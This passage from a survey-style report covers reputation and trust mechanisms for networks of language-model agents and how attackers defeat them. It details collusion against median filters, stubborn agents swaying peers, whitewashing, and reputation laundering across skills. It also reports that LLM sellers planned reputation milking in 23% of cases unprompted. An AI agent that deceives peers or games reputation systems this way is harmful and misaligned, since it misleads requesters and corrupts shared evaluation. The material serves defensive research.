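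The results against fake identities were clearer. With 300 fake identities added to 1,000 honest nodes, the network correctly accepted or rejected proposed models 84.2% of the time when reputation determined voting power. The figure was 62.8% when each new identity had to solve a computing puzzle before voting, and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. New identities start with a reputation of 0.5. If the honest nodes are at 0.85, the 300 fakes hold about 15% of the voting weight, compared with 23% under equal votes. New identities must also wait 100 cycles before taking part in the most important votes.

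All these reputations depend on the public set of labelled images. Jia and colleagues say that their design removes the need for a central server with private test data but still relies on an outside reference benchmark. Participants have to agree that the benchmark is accurate and representative, and nodes may learn to do well on it without getting better at the real task. The report in the data-analysis example also has no answer key comparable to the images' correct labels. For such tasks, Jia and colleagues suggest using language models as judges, which would bring back the risk of dishonest or mistaken evaluators.

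### Hidden test answers

Nodes can train on a public benchmark's answers, which makes their scores meaningless. *DEP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that can keep the answers on a server run by the benchmark's owner. A user's software requests the questions, runs the model and sends back its outputs, which the server scores with its own code before returning the result. Owners can instead release the files for users to run locally, but this exposes the answers.

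By February 2026, Peng and colleagues had adapted more than 60 benchmarks to DEP. In a study with eight people, setting up an adapted benchmark took three minutes on average, compared with 45 minutes for writing an evaluation script by hand. The researchers did not test DEP with dishonest participants. DEP hides the answers but not the questions, so a node could have a stronger model answer them and submit the outputs as its own. Unless the server limits attempts, a node could also submit many slightly different sets of outputs and work out the right answers from the changes in its score. Everyone else must trust the server's owner to score fairly. DEP also cannot yet evaluate agents on tasks with complex outside interactions, such as developing software, which limits its use in an agent network.

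### Sealed scores

Commit-reveal, or sealed scoring, stops evaluators from copying each other's scores or changing their own after seeing the rest. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, add a further condition, that the evaluator must seal its score before learning which model wrote the answer. Their protocol has two phases:

1. The evaluator scores the anonymous answer and chooses a secret random number, called a salt. It publishes a hash of the two on a blockchain. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from the original data but practically impossible to reverse.
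2. The answering model then reveals its identity, and the evaluator publishes its score and salt. A program on the blockchain computes the hash again and accepts the score only if the two hashes match.

The salt is necessary because there are few possible scores. Without it, if scores were whole numbers from 0 to 100, anyone could compute all 101 hashes and see which one matched.

To test whether anonymity matters, Pardasani and Singh had seven models score three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without the author's name. On questions about the geopolitics of computer chips, GLM 5.1 scored the Indian model Sarvam M an average of 7 points higher when it knew the author. On factual questions, most changes were small. But the evidence of bias is weak overall. In the final analysis of 18 evaluator-author pairs, two showed a statistically significant change on subjective questions and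 one on factual questions. Chance alone would produce about one in each set. Pardasani and Singh describe the work as a pilot and call for larger samples. They also note that an evaluator may recognise an author's writing style, and an agent could privately tell an accomplice which answer is its own.

Evaluators can still agree on a false score in advance. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, examined this weakness in CoEvalChain, which combines commit-reveal with a filter for reports far from the median. They took 100 real evaluation scores for one model on a general-knowledge benchmark and replaced some of them with the same inflated score. Ten false reports raised the model's combined score from 71.90% to 72.70%, enough to overtake a rival model at 72.46%.

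With 50 false reports, the filter kept all 50 and only ten of the honest ones. It removes reports that are unusually far from the median compared with the typical distance. Fifty identical reports make that typical distance very small, so most honest reports appear to be outliers. The remaining reports agreed closely, so the calculated margin of error shrank as the result moved further from the truth. CoEvalChain also pays evaluators according to how close their scores are to the median, so a large enough group of colluders would be paid for its false scores.

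### Scripted attackers

The attackers in most of these experiments followed crude scripts, such as always giving full marks. A careful attacker could be much harder to detect. In the example with honest scores of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, two colluders that report 0.63 raise the median to 0.62, the same as if they had reported 1.0. Their scores are also closer to the median than the honest score of 0.58, so a system that rewards agreement would pay and trust them more than the evaluator that gave it.

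Jia and colleagues tested one attack of this type, in which colluders estimated the normal spread of honest updates and used it to disguise their own updates. It reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 67.3%, compared with 72.6% under the cruder attack with the same share of dishonest nodes. These colluders were also dishonest from the start, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that reputation milking (behaving well first and attacking later) would delay detection.

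The researchers also set the number of dishonest nodes or reports in their attack experiments, whereas a Sybil attacker can keep adding identities. Knowing that a system tolerates 30% dishonest nodes is therefore of little use without knowing how hard it is to add an identity. Fortytwo makes this harder with entry tests, CoEvalChain with a deposit and OpenCLAW-Nexus with a waiting period, but attackers in the experiments did not have to meet these requirements.

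## Experiments in which agents learn whom to believe

Agents that work together repeatedly can each keep a private record of the others and give more weight to those that have proved reliable. A liar then has to deceive every agent separately instead of distorting one shared score, and each agent can compare what others report with its own experience.

### Three ratings for every peer

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPS, a system that sends each message to the agents whose declared roles match it. Every agent keeps three ratings of each peer. The first-hand rating records the quality of the work the agent has seen from the peer. The witness rating records how well the peer's reports about others have matched the agent's own view. The overall reputation combines first-hand evidence with the reports the agent accepts,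 and the agent uses it to decide whether to send the peer more work.

Each rating is a form of Beta score that measures misbehaviour, so lower is better. It consists of two counts, *x* for bad outcomes and *y* for good ones, which both start at 1. After each observation,

new *x* = λ*x* + *s* and new *y* = λ*y* + (1 − *s*),

where *s* is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one. With λ = 0.9, old evidence gradually fades. The rating is *x*/(*x* + *y*), and an agent deals only with peers whose overall reputation is below 0.7.

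Suppose A meets C for the first time, so C's rating is 0.5. A's watchdog, a language model that checks incoming work, finds an error in C's first output. The counts become 1.9 and 0.9, and the rating rises to 0.68. After a second error, the counts are 2.71 and 0.81, the rating is 0.77, and A stops sending C work. The counts for an agent with a long clean record settle near 0 and 10, so by the same formula it can deliver 12 bad outputs in a row before A drops it, which favours reputation milking.

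A can also ask a witness, B, about C. It accepts B's report if it already trusts B as a witness or if the report is close enough to its own view. A measures closeness by dividing the difference between the two ratings by their combined uncertainty (the square root of the sum of their variances). Suppose B reports counts of 1 and 9 for C, a rating of 0.1. The result is 3.1 if A has already seen C's two errors, but only 1.3 if A has never dealt with C. With a tolerance of 2, A would reject the report and lower its trust in B as a witness in the first case, but accept the report in the second. When A has no experience of C, the result can't exceed 1.73, so at that tolerance A would accept any report about C, even a false one.

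Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They made some agents lie by changing their instructions. The table shows accuracy.

| Honest agents | Liars | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Best rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% | 32.0% |
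| 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% | 52.9% |

The liars could not win by outnumbering the honest agents because the watchdogs judge each output directly instead of counting votes. But the watchdogs ran on the same model as the agents, which scored 81.7% by itself, so with three liars out of five, the whole network answered only about two more questions correctly than the model alone. A watchdog would recognise fewer false answers on tasks it could not do itself.

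The results also provide little evidence about the witness ratings, because the liars gave bad answers and Li and colleagues report no separate test of agents that lied about their peers. Their published pseudocode updates reputations from first-hand evidence only. They acknowledge that the system is vulnerable until the watchdogs have collected enough evidence.

### Sharing a reward by contribution

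Instead of private ratings, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent one central credibility score, starting at 0.5. A team answers a question, and a coordinator combines the answers, relying more on credible agents. An outside judge gives the final answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution to it. Then

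new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × *r*),

where η sets the speed of learning. If agents answer separately, the system can calculate contributions as Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in reward from adding its answer to each possible group of the others' answers. If the agents talk first, the judge reads the conversation and estimates the contributions.

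By this formula, even an honest agent loses credibility if it contributed to a discussion that ended in a wrong answer. The paper's worked examples fit a gentler rule, which compares each agent's contribution with the team's average. After one wrong answer, an agent that had contributed nothing rose from 0.484 to 0.494, while one with a 40% share fell from 0.403 to 0.395. The judge can still misjudge who was responsible. In the same example, another agent had given the team's eventual wrong answer at every step, but the judge assigned it an average share, so it kept its score of 0.514, the highest in the team.

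Ebrahimi and colleagues tested adversarial majorities, with three of five agents trying to mislead the others in the main experiments. The models had 3 to 7 billion parameters. When the agents talked before answering, adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised accuracy by 5 to 51 percentage points in all but one of the reported comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 65% to 75.5%. When the agents answered separately, the gains were only about 2 to 6 points.

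Simple majority voting did even better on school mathematics, which is surprising because most of the agents were dishonest. The adversaries occasionally switched to the right answer, possibly because honest agents had persuaded them, so they were weaker opponents than their number suggests. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were adversarial, while the alternatives never exceeded 24%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so even 31% accuracy would be of little use to a requester.

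The results depend heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a 3-billion-parameter model cut Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics by 54%. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often approved faulty code, although it had a reference solution and tests. The teams solved 12 to 16% of a sample of 50 problems, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving the task directly to a stronger judge might work better than using a team.

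### One agent that never changes its mind

The agent that repeated its wrong answer at every step had used a simple and effective tactic. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analyse it with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group. In each round,

new belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × neighbours' average].

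Here γ is an agent's attachment to its first belief, and α is its reluctance to move from its current one. Each neighbour has a trust weight in the neighbours' average, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose five honest agents initially give a false answer a probability of 0, while an attacker always gives it 1. Each agent hears all the others and trusts them equally, so the attacker has a weight of 0.2. If γ = 0 and α = 0.5 for the honest agents, their belief in the false answer moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 1 in each round. It reaches 0.65 after ten rounds and keeps approaching 1. Abedini and colleagues give the general result that if one agent never changes its belief, and all the others keep listening and have no attachment to their first beliefs, the others will eventually adopt that agent's belief.

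Halving the attacker's trust weight to 0.1 only slows the rise in the honest agents' belief, which is 0.40 after ten rounds but still approaches 1. Trust weights permanently limit the attacker's influence only if the honest agents also keep some attachment to their first beliefs. With an attachment of γ = 0.2, their belief settles at 0.29 when the attacker's weight is 0.2, and at 0.17 when it is 0.1. Too much attachment, however, stops agents from learning from each other.

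The limit also disappears if agents hear from only one source. In a star-shaped network, where a central agent talks to everyone and the others talk only to it, a stubborn agent at the centre has a trust weight of 1 by default. In the example, the other agents' belief in the false answer settles at 0.67, and adjusting the weights among neighbours cannot reduce it.

Language-model agents behaved much as the model predicts. Abedini and colleagues had groups of agents discuss 200 multiple-choice questions about common sense and choosing software tools, for ten rounds each. The fitted formula accounted for 85 to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the language model and the task. On questions that groups of six answered correctly without an attacker, an attacker at the centre of a star-shaped network turned 65% of honest agents' answers from right to wrong. The figure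 was 33% when all the agents talked to each other, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star. Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally made attacks less successful.

The system's owner set trust weights by testing each agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers. An agent that got 80% right received a weight of 0.8², or 0.64. Each message carried its sender's weight, which the agents were told to treat as the main factor in their decisions. The table shows the share of honest answers that the attacker changed, averaged over the three arrangements.

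| Model | No trust weights | Warm-up test | Warm-up test, attacker answers it honestly | The same, with later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

An attacker that answered the warm-up questions honestly did far more damage than it could have without trust weights, because the weights led the other agents to believe it. Later checks on a random fifth of the questions repaired much of the harm, but three of the five models still did worse than with no trust weights. The checks also require an owner who knows the right answers. Abedini and colleagues point out that an attacker interested only in certain decisions could behave well on everything the test questions cover.

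### Copies of one model

Agents that agree can also mislead a group unintentionally. Suppose three agents, each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, all answer "yes". If they use different models that make independent errors, the odds in favour of "yes" are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%. If they are copies of one model and make identical errors, the second and third answers add no information, and the probability stays at 70%. Real copies fall between these cases because random variation and different instructions make their answers differ a little.

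Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, limit the combined influence of such copies when a group chooses its final answer. For *m* agents that run on the same model,

group's weight ≤ largest member's weight × [1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1)].

Three equal copies of a model count as 1.11 agents, and a hundred count as 2.35. The system also doesn't count copies as separate sources when it measures how many agents support an answer. It selects seven of ten agents to decide the answer, and tries to include at least three models and no more than three copies of any one model.

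MiniRep also checks each answer before counting it, so a good record cannot guarantee influence. A specially trained model of 1.5 billion parameters estimates whether the answer is right, and a second small program looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees. The system then multiplies the agent's historical weight by

exp(3 × quality above the median − 8 × risk).

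An agent that gives an answer of average quality with a risk of 0.5 keeps only 2% of its usual weight. Recent quality falls quickly after a bad answer and rises slowly after a good one.

In the experiments, up to three of ten agents were malicious. Zhang and colleagues combined seven types of attack with different models and choices of malicious agent, giving 112 conditions for each of three sets of 100 tasks. The "best alternative" column shows the rule that had the highest average under attack in a group that included majority voting, the Beta score and EigenTrust.

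| Task and measure | MiniRep under attack | Best alternative under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, accuracy | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Programming, first attempt correct | 78.2% | 77.9% |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.2% | 19.6% |
| Labelling emotions, with partial credit | 33.9% | 34.9% |

Resistance to attacks explains only part of MiniRep's large gain in mathematics. MiniRep led the Beta score by 11.5 points without attackers and by 7.6 points under attack. It could inspect the current answer before deciding, while the alternatives relied on past performance or treated all agents equally. The comparison with EigenTrust is especially limited because the agents did not rate each other, so there was no trust to propagate.

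Zhang and colleagues compared whole systems, so these averages do not show how much the limit on copies contributed. The set-up also helped MiniRep. Its detector can flag at most 30% of agents, exactly the share that was malicious, and its training covered five of the seven types of attack. The agents did not debate in these tests, so the attackers had no chance to persuade other agents.

The limit on copies also requires the system to know which model each agent runs. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable where a managed registry records the information. In an open network, an owner could escape the limit by registering a hundred copies under different model names. Even accurate names would not solve the problem completely, since different models can share errors.

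### Gossip and cooperation

Agents can also use what they hear to decide whom to help. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one agent can give up something of value to give another a larger benefit. Partners change every round and never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will help only if others will later reward it for doing so.

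Zhu and colleagues prove that such agents never help if only the two partners know what happened. If recipients tell everyone, cooperation can last, provided that

value of the next round relative to the present one ≥ cost of helping / benefit of help.

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 5, mutual help can be an equilibrium as long as agents value the next round at least 20% as much as the present one. Each agent helps only those whom nobody has reported for refusing, so an agent that refuses loses more in future help than it keeps by refusing. This works only if the game has no known end. Everyone refusing is also an equilibrium, because gossip has no effect if recipients lie or everyone ignores their reports.

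In ALIGN, an agent that observes an action broadcasts a gossip message about it in one of five tones. The more negative tones warn of disapproval and possible exclusion. Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and LLaMA 4 Maverick never helped, as the theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time. Gossip consistently increased cooperation across eight language models and several games, including a simulated market. Models built for reasoning followed the incentives more closely, helping when a reputation would benefit them and refusing when it would not.

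Zhu and colleagues tested false gossip and groups of colluding gossipers. They report that cooperation survived both because agents compared gossip with their own experience and discounted unreliable messages. They also found that simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace written messages. However, recipients in the helping game know for certain whether they received help. An agent that receives a data analysis may not know whether the analysis is good, so even its honest gossip could be wrong.

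### From small groups to open networks

The four systems for answering questions each rely on a different source to recognise a wrong answer.

| System | Agents in attack tests | Largest share of attackers | What identifies wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 5 or 10 | 3 of 5 | Each agent's own language model |
| Credibility scoring | 5 | 4 of 5 | An outside judge, sometimes with reference answers |
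| Trust weights against stubborn agents | 4 to 8 | 1 of 4 | An owner with known answers |
| MiniRep | 10 | 3 of 10 | A small trained model and agreement among agents |

The systems that withstood dishonest majorities did so because they had a way other than voting to identify wrong answers. This could also work in a larger network, but only for tasks where wrong answers can be identified without a vote. Nearly all the questions in these experiments had known answers, which made it possible to train a checker, test the agents or measure the results.

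The experiments also kept the membership fixed, which ruled out whitewashing. In RAPS, a new identity starts at 0.5, within the limit of 0.7, and can deliver two bad outputs to an agent before that agent drops it. It can then do the same to the next agent, unless that agent asks the first one about it. Credibility scores also start at 0.5. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, all five agents had fallen below that level, so each would have gained by rejoining under a new identity.

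MiniRep makes whitewashing much less attractive by giving newcomers very low initial scores, but this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Under MiniRep's formula, an agent whose long-term scores for quality and correctness have both reached 0.6 has about 5,000 times the historical weight of a newcomer.

Having more agents also offers less protection when an attacker can create identities for free. In the example with five honest agents, γ = 0.2 and equal trust, a single attacker raised their belief in the false answer to 0.29. If the attacker ran 20 identities, the belief would settle at 0.63. Testing every newcomer before trusting it would make the attacker do more work, but under Abedini and colleagues' warm-up scheme each identity would need only ten correct answers, which a capable model could easily supply.

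## Carrying a reputation from one skill to another

The agents in these small groups mostly built their records on one kind of task. In an open network, an agent may offer many skills, and a good record in one can be a poor guide to another. The best system now scores 96.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a test of turning questions into database queries. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 210 broader data tasks from a simulated food delivery company. The models had to search 235 tables and then act, for example by filing a forecast or banning fraudulent accounts. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks. A requester with a dataset to analyse should not rely on an agent's record of writing queries.

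Keeping a separate score for each skill avoids this mistake but leaves each score with little evidence. An agent with 40 rated jobs across ten skills averages only four per skill. In a June 2026 study, Xia and Wang examined when skill-specific scores are worth having, how much evidence one skill should borrow from another, and whether borrowing is safe. They considered only skills where a program can check the result, so the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion.

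### The borrowing formula

Suppose an agent has attempted the target skill *n* times, with an average score of *s* between 0 and 1. It has also attempted a related skill *m* times, with an average score of *r*. Xia and Wang estimate its competence at the target skill as

estimate = (*n* × *s* + β × *m* × *r*) / (*n* + β × *m*).

The number β sets how much an attempt at a related skill counts compared with a direct attempt. Each related skill adds a term to the top and bottom of the fraction. Setting β to 0 scores each skill only on direct attempts, and setting it to 1 across all skills gives one global score.

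An agent that averaged 0.5 in two direct attempts and 0.9 in 20 related ones gets an estimate of 0.50 with β = 0, 0.70 with β = 0.1 and 0.86 with β = 1. The related attempts matter less as direct attempts accumulate. After 50 direct attempts averaging 0.5, the estimate with β = 0.1 would be only 0.52.

To judge the choices that result, Xia and Wang use routing regret:

regret = best available agent's true competence − chosen agent's true competence.

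If the router picks an agent with a true competence of 0.7 when one with 0.9 is available, the regret is 0.2.

### When skill-specific scores help

Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills in two related groups. Borrowing evidence from other skills helped most when the agents differed greatly, each had little evidence and the skills were related. When the agents were very different and had one attempt per skill, borrowing cut average regret from 0.176 to 0.107. With plenty of evidence, separate scores for each skill did just as well, and when the agents were similar, one global score was enough.

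Borrowing between unrelated skills increased regret, so Xia and Wang also tried multiplying β by the correlation between the two skills, measured across all agents, and ignoring negative correlations. In the simulation, this version never did worse than keeping the skills separate. They chose β = 0.1, the smallest value that gave nearly all the benefit, because stronger borrowing also made the simulated attacks more successful.

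Before using such scores, an operator can check existing records with Xia and Wang's Conditional Information Value Test. It compares three ways of choosing an agent: the one with the best overall average, the best one for each skill, and the best one for each task. The last is an upper limit, since a router can't identify the best agent for a task in advance. A network passes if choosing by skill gains at least 0.03 over the single best agent, choosing by task gains at least 0.05, and the best agent is not the same for every skill. Xia and Wang set these thresholds by judgement, not by a test of statistical significance.

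### Fourteen AppWorld agents

Xia and Wang applied the test to published records from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where programs check whether an agent has completed its task. The records covered 14 agents that attempted the same 168 tasks. The agents were built from four language models and four ways of organising an agent's work. Xia and Wang treated each task's main app as the skill, which gave seven skills, including phone, notes, payments and music.

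| Way of choosing | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall agent for everything | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| Best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| Best agent for each task | 0.933 | 79.8% |

Choosing an agent by app gained 0.041, which was enough to pass. The best agent varied by app. An agent based on GPT-4 Turbo led on phone tasks, while one based on GPT-4o led on payments and another GPT-4o agent led on music. But choosing by app achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain from choosing by task.

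The result varied when Xia and Wang divided the tasks by difficulty and added a harder set of 380.

| Tasks | Attempts per agent and app | Correlation between apps | Gain from choosing by app |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 168 | 24 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Difficulty 1 | 11 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty 2 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Difficulty 3 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder set | 48 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

The harder set failed the test. Xia and Wang attribute the pattern to correlation, since there is little to gain from using specialists when agents are good at the same things. Luck could produce a similar pattern. With only about ten attempts per app, the agent that looks best will often be the luckiest one, which makes the gain look larger. The gains were largest where there were fewest attempts. Choosing agents on half the tasks and measuring them on the other half would help separate the two explanations.

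The AppWorld agents use models from 2024, but the average gain from specialisation also looks small among newer ones. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, compared six models on 14 benchmarks using figures that OpenAI published in July 2026. The best single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6% of the top score on each benchmark, so choosing the best model for each would have added 2.4 points. The difference can be much larger on individual skills. On a software repair test, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Sol 64.6%. Xia and Wang expect the average gain to grow as marketplaces fill with more specialised agents, though they have no data from such a market.

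Treating each app as one skill may also be too crude. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) altered AppWorld tasks so that agents had to consult the user, for example about which of several shirts to return. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of these tasks, but 78.1% when it received the missing information at the start. Knowing when to ask is a separate skill that a score for each app would not show.

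### One perfect job elsewhere

Borrowing also gives a dishonest agent a way to get work it can't do. Suppose an agent completes one easy note-taking task perfectly and has never attempted a phone task. With *n* = 0, *m* = 1 and *r* = 1, its estimate for phone tasks is

(0 + β × 1 × 1) / (0 + β × 1) = β/β = 1.

This holds for any β above zero, so the agent outranks an honest phone specialist whose estimate is 0.9. Unlike an agent that makes false capability claims, it has a genuine record, but in the wrong skill. An honest beginner with one perfect note-taking job would also get an estimate of 1, so the same thing can happen without dishonesty.

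Xia and Wang call this attack laundering. They added a simulated attacker to the AppWorld records, with note-taking as the easy skill and phone tasks as the target. Agents' scores in the two skills had a correlation of 0.86, so borrowing between them looked reasonable. With the attacker present, regret on phone tasks rose from 0 to 0.94, because the router chose the attacker, which had no competence at those tasks, over an agent that scored 0.94.

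The attack also worked when combined with whitewashing and when the attacker split its note-taking jobs among up to six identities. Splitting the jobs did not hurt the attacker, because each identity still had a perfect average. The attack failed when the attacker already had mixed results on phone tasks, because the failures among them lowered its estimate.

Laundering resembles the form of reputation milking in which an agent uses small deals to prepare for a large fraud. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) questioned GPT-4o sellers in a simulated market about their plans and detected an intention to do this in 23% of cases, although nobody had told the sellers to cheat. These were stated intentions, and the market's rules made cheating the most profitable strategy, but the result suggests that an agent told only to maximise profit could think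 of the tactic by itself.

### A misleading verdict

The attacker also distorted the test an operator would use to check whether skill-specific scores are worthwhile. For phone tasks, the measured value of these scores fell from +0.19 without the attacker to −0.06 when the attacker was included in the comparison, so the scores appeared to do harm.

The change comes from the overall averages. The best phone agent scored 0.936 on phone tasks, 0.192 above the baseline of 0.744 set by the best overall agent. The attacker has attempted only note-taking and has never failed, so its overall average is 1. That average becomes the new baseline, and the difference falls to 0.936 − 1 = −0.064.

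An operator who believed this verdict would go back to a single global score, where the attacker also ranks first. Comparing only agents with direct phone experience restores the verdict of +0.19. Even that figure may be too high. The baseline of 0.744 is almost the same as the best overall agent's average across all seven apps, so part of the difference may come from phone tasks being easier than the others.

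### Why limits on borrowing fail

A rate limit on the note-taking jobs that count towards an agent's score does not help, because after *B* perfect jobs the estimate is β*B*/β*B*, which is 1 whether *B* is 1 or 1,000. A cap on β fails for the same reason. The estimate is also 1 if the total weight of borrowed evidence is capped at, for example, 0.05 (0.05/0.05), or if β is reduced according to the correlation between the skills (0.086/0.086). All these measures reduce the weight of borrowed evidence relative to direct evidence, so they have no effect when the attacker has no direct evidence.

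Xia and Wang also tried flagging agents that had a perfect record in the easy skill and no record in the target skill. This flagged every attacker and no honest agents, but regret stayed at 0.94 because the router did not act on the flags.

They conclude that the defence has to depend on whether direct evidence exists. For their formula this is right, but the formula lacks the Beta score's extra success and failure. With them, the attacker's estimate would be

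(β*B* + 1) / (β*B* + 2).

With β = 0.1, one perfect note-taking job would give the attacker a score of only 0.52. A specialist with nine successes in ten phone tasks would score 10/12, or 0.83, without counting borrowed evidence, and the attacker would need more than 40 perfect jobs to overtake it. Capping borrowed evidence would also work. If it could never count for more than two direct attempts, the attacker's score could not exceed 0.75. Xia and Wang did not test this remedy.

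### Refusing to borrow without direct evidence

The only defence that worked in the tests was the zero-evidence gate, which lets an agent borrow reputation from related skills only after it has attempted the target skill at least once. The gate reduced the attacker's regret from 0.94 to 0 and left the honest agents' scores unchanged, because they had all attempted phone tasks.

An attacker can get past the gate by attempting one phone task and failing. Its estimate then becomes

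0.1*B* / (1 + 0.1*B*),

so the number of note-taking jobs matters again. In Xia and Wang's tests, an attacker with one failure needed 64 perfect jobs to win phone tasks, which gave it an estimate of 0.86. That was enough to beat an agent with an actual phone score of 0.94, because borrowing had pulled the honest agent's estimate down. With two or more failures, the attacker did not win with up to 64 jobs. By the formula, however, 128 jobs would offset two failures just as 64 offset one. The price of getting round the rule is therefore about 64 cheap jobs for each failure. If a job costs a cent, that is 64 cents.

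An attacker must do more to pass the gate where the honest specialists are better, so the gate protects most where skill-specific scores are most valuable. Xia and Wang do not claim that the gate makes the system Sybil-proof, which Cheng and Friedman proved impossible for symmetric scores.

An attacker could avoid even this setback by succeeding once. It might get lucky on an easy phone task, or pay a competent agent to do one and submit the result as its own. Its direct average would then be 1, and if its note-taking record were perfect, its estimate would also be 1. Completely separate scores have the same weakness if one success gives a perfect average, so a router also needs to consider how much evidence it has.

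The gate makes it hard for honest agents to get a first job in a new skill. Tomašev and colleagues suggest signed credentials for specific skills and limits on the value of transactions that low-trust agents may handle, both of which could help. An agent could also put down a deposit on its claim to have the skill. In the market that Lei and colleagues simulated, sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality and lost it if a buyer showed the claim was false. Sales of poor goods as good ones fell from an average of 46 per run to 14. But buyers in that market always discovered the true quality after paying, whereas requesters often can't.

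### Topic vectors in TrustFlow

Other designs decide how related two skills are by comparing text. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, represents each agent's reputation as a vector, a list of 384 numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Its direction shows the agent's field and its length shows how much trust the agent has accumulated. When one agent uses another, the trust that passes between them depends on the topic of the job. A request becomes an arrow of length 1, and

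score = length of the agent's arrow × similarity of the two directions.

Under this rule, an agent with a large reputation in one field can outrank an agent with a smaller reputation in the field requested. If two fields have a similarity of 0.5, an agent with 10 units of trust in the first scores 5 on requests in the second and beats a specialist with 4. Exploiting this requires a lot of accumulated trust, unlike the attack on Xia and Wang's formula, so limits on cheap jobs could make it harder.

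Seliuchenko tested several attacks on a network of 50 agents in eight fields. Without an attack, 78% of the agents in the top five search results came from the right field, and no attack lowered this by more than 4 percentage points. A result counted as correct if the agent's field matched the request, regardless of how well the agent worked. One test, called "reputation laundering", passed trust through an intermediary agent rather than carrying a genuine record from one skill to another. An agent's starting reputation comes partly from its own published content, so false capability claims can also affect it.

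### Separate records in AgentReputation

AgentReputation (May 2026) is a proposed framework for marketplaces where agents debug software, write patches and audit security. It gives each agent separate "reputation cards" for different domains and types of task, so a record in debugging does not count as a record in security auditing. Each record also shows how the work was checked, since passing a quick automated test is weaker evidence than passing an expert's review. A policy engine uses the cards to decide which agents get work and access, and can require stricter checks when the risk or uncertainty is high.

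The framework is a design with a list of research questions and no experimental results. Keeping the cards strictly separate should stop the attack that Xia and Wang describe. Separation amounts to setting β to zero, so an agent with a perfect debugging record would still have an empty card for security audits.

If one card covered all debugging, an agent could still build its record on trivial bugs and win work on difficult ones. Labels showing how strongly the work was checked would not prevent this, because an expert can confirm that a trivial repair is correct. Narrower cards would make the tactic harder but leave less evidence on each, which is the problem that borrowing evidence from related cards was meant to solve. AgentReputation leaves the treatment of newcomers to future research. If it filled an agent's empty card with evidence from a related one, the tactic could work again.

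## What a public registry of agents shows

AgentReputation is still a design, but a simpler public system for rating agents has been running since January 2026. It uses ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents and their ratings on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that also runs small programs. Anyone can read the ledger, so researchers can count the agents, see which accounts rated them and work out what each rating cost.

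### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token, held in the owner's wallet (an account controlled by a cryptographic key). The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses. De Rossi and colleagues note that the registry can prove that a file belongs to an agent, but not that the advertised skills are real or harmless.

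Each feedback record in the reputation registry contains the rated agent's number, the reviewer's wallet, a value and up to two free-text tags, such as "uptime" or "quality". The value can be anything up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. A reviewer can also link to a file with further details, including proof of payment.

The validation registry is for independent checks, such as a second party repeating the work or a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. These checks could supply the evidence that ratings often lack, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong, Li and colleagues, found no working validation registry on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

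The reputation registry rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to manage it. But it identifies them only by their wallets, so an owner can move a little money to a new wallet and rate the agent from there. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registry, lists the rejection among common errors and tells users to connect a different wallet. The advice may be meant for developers testing their software, but an owner who wants to cheat can also follow it.

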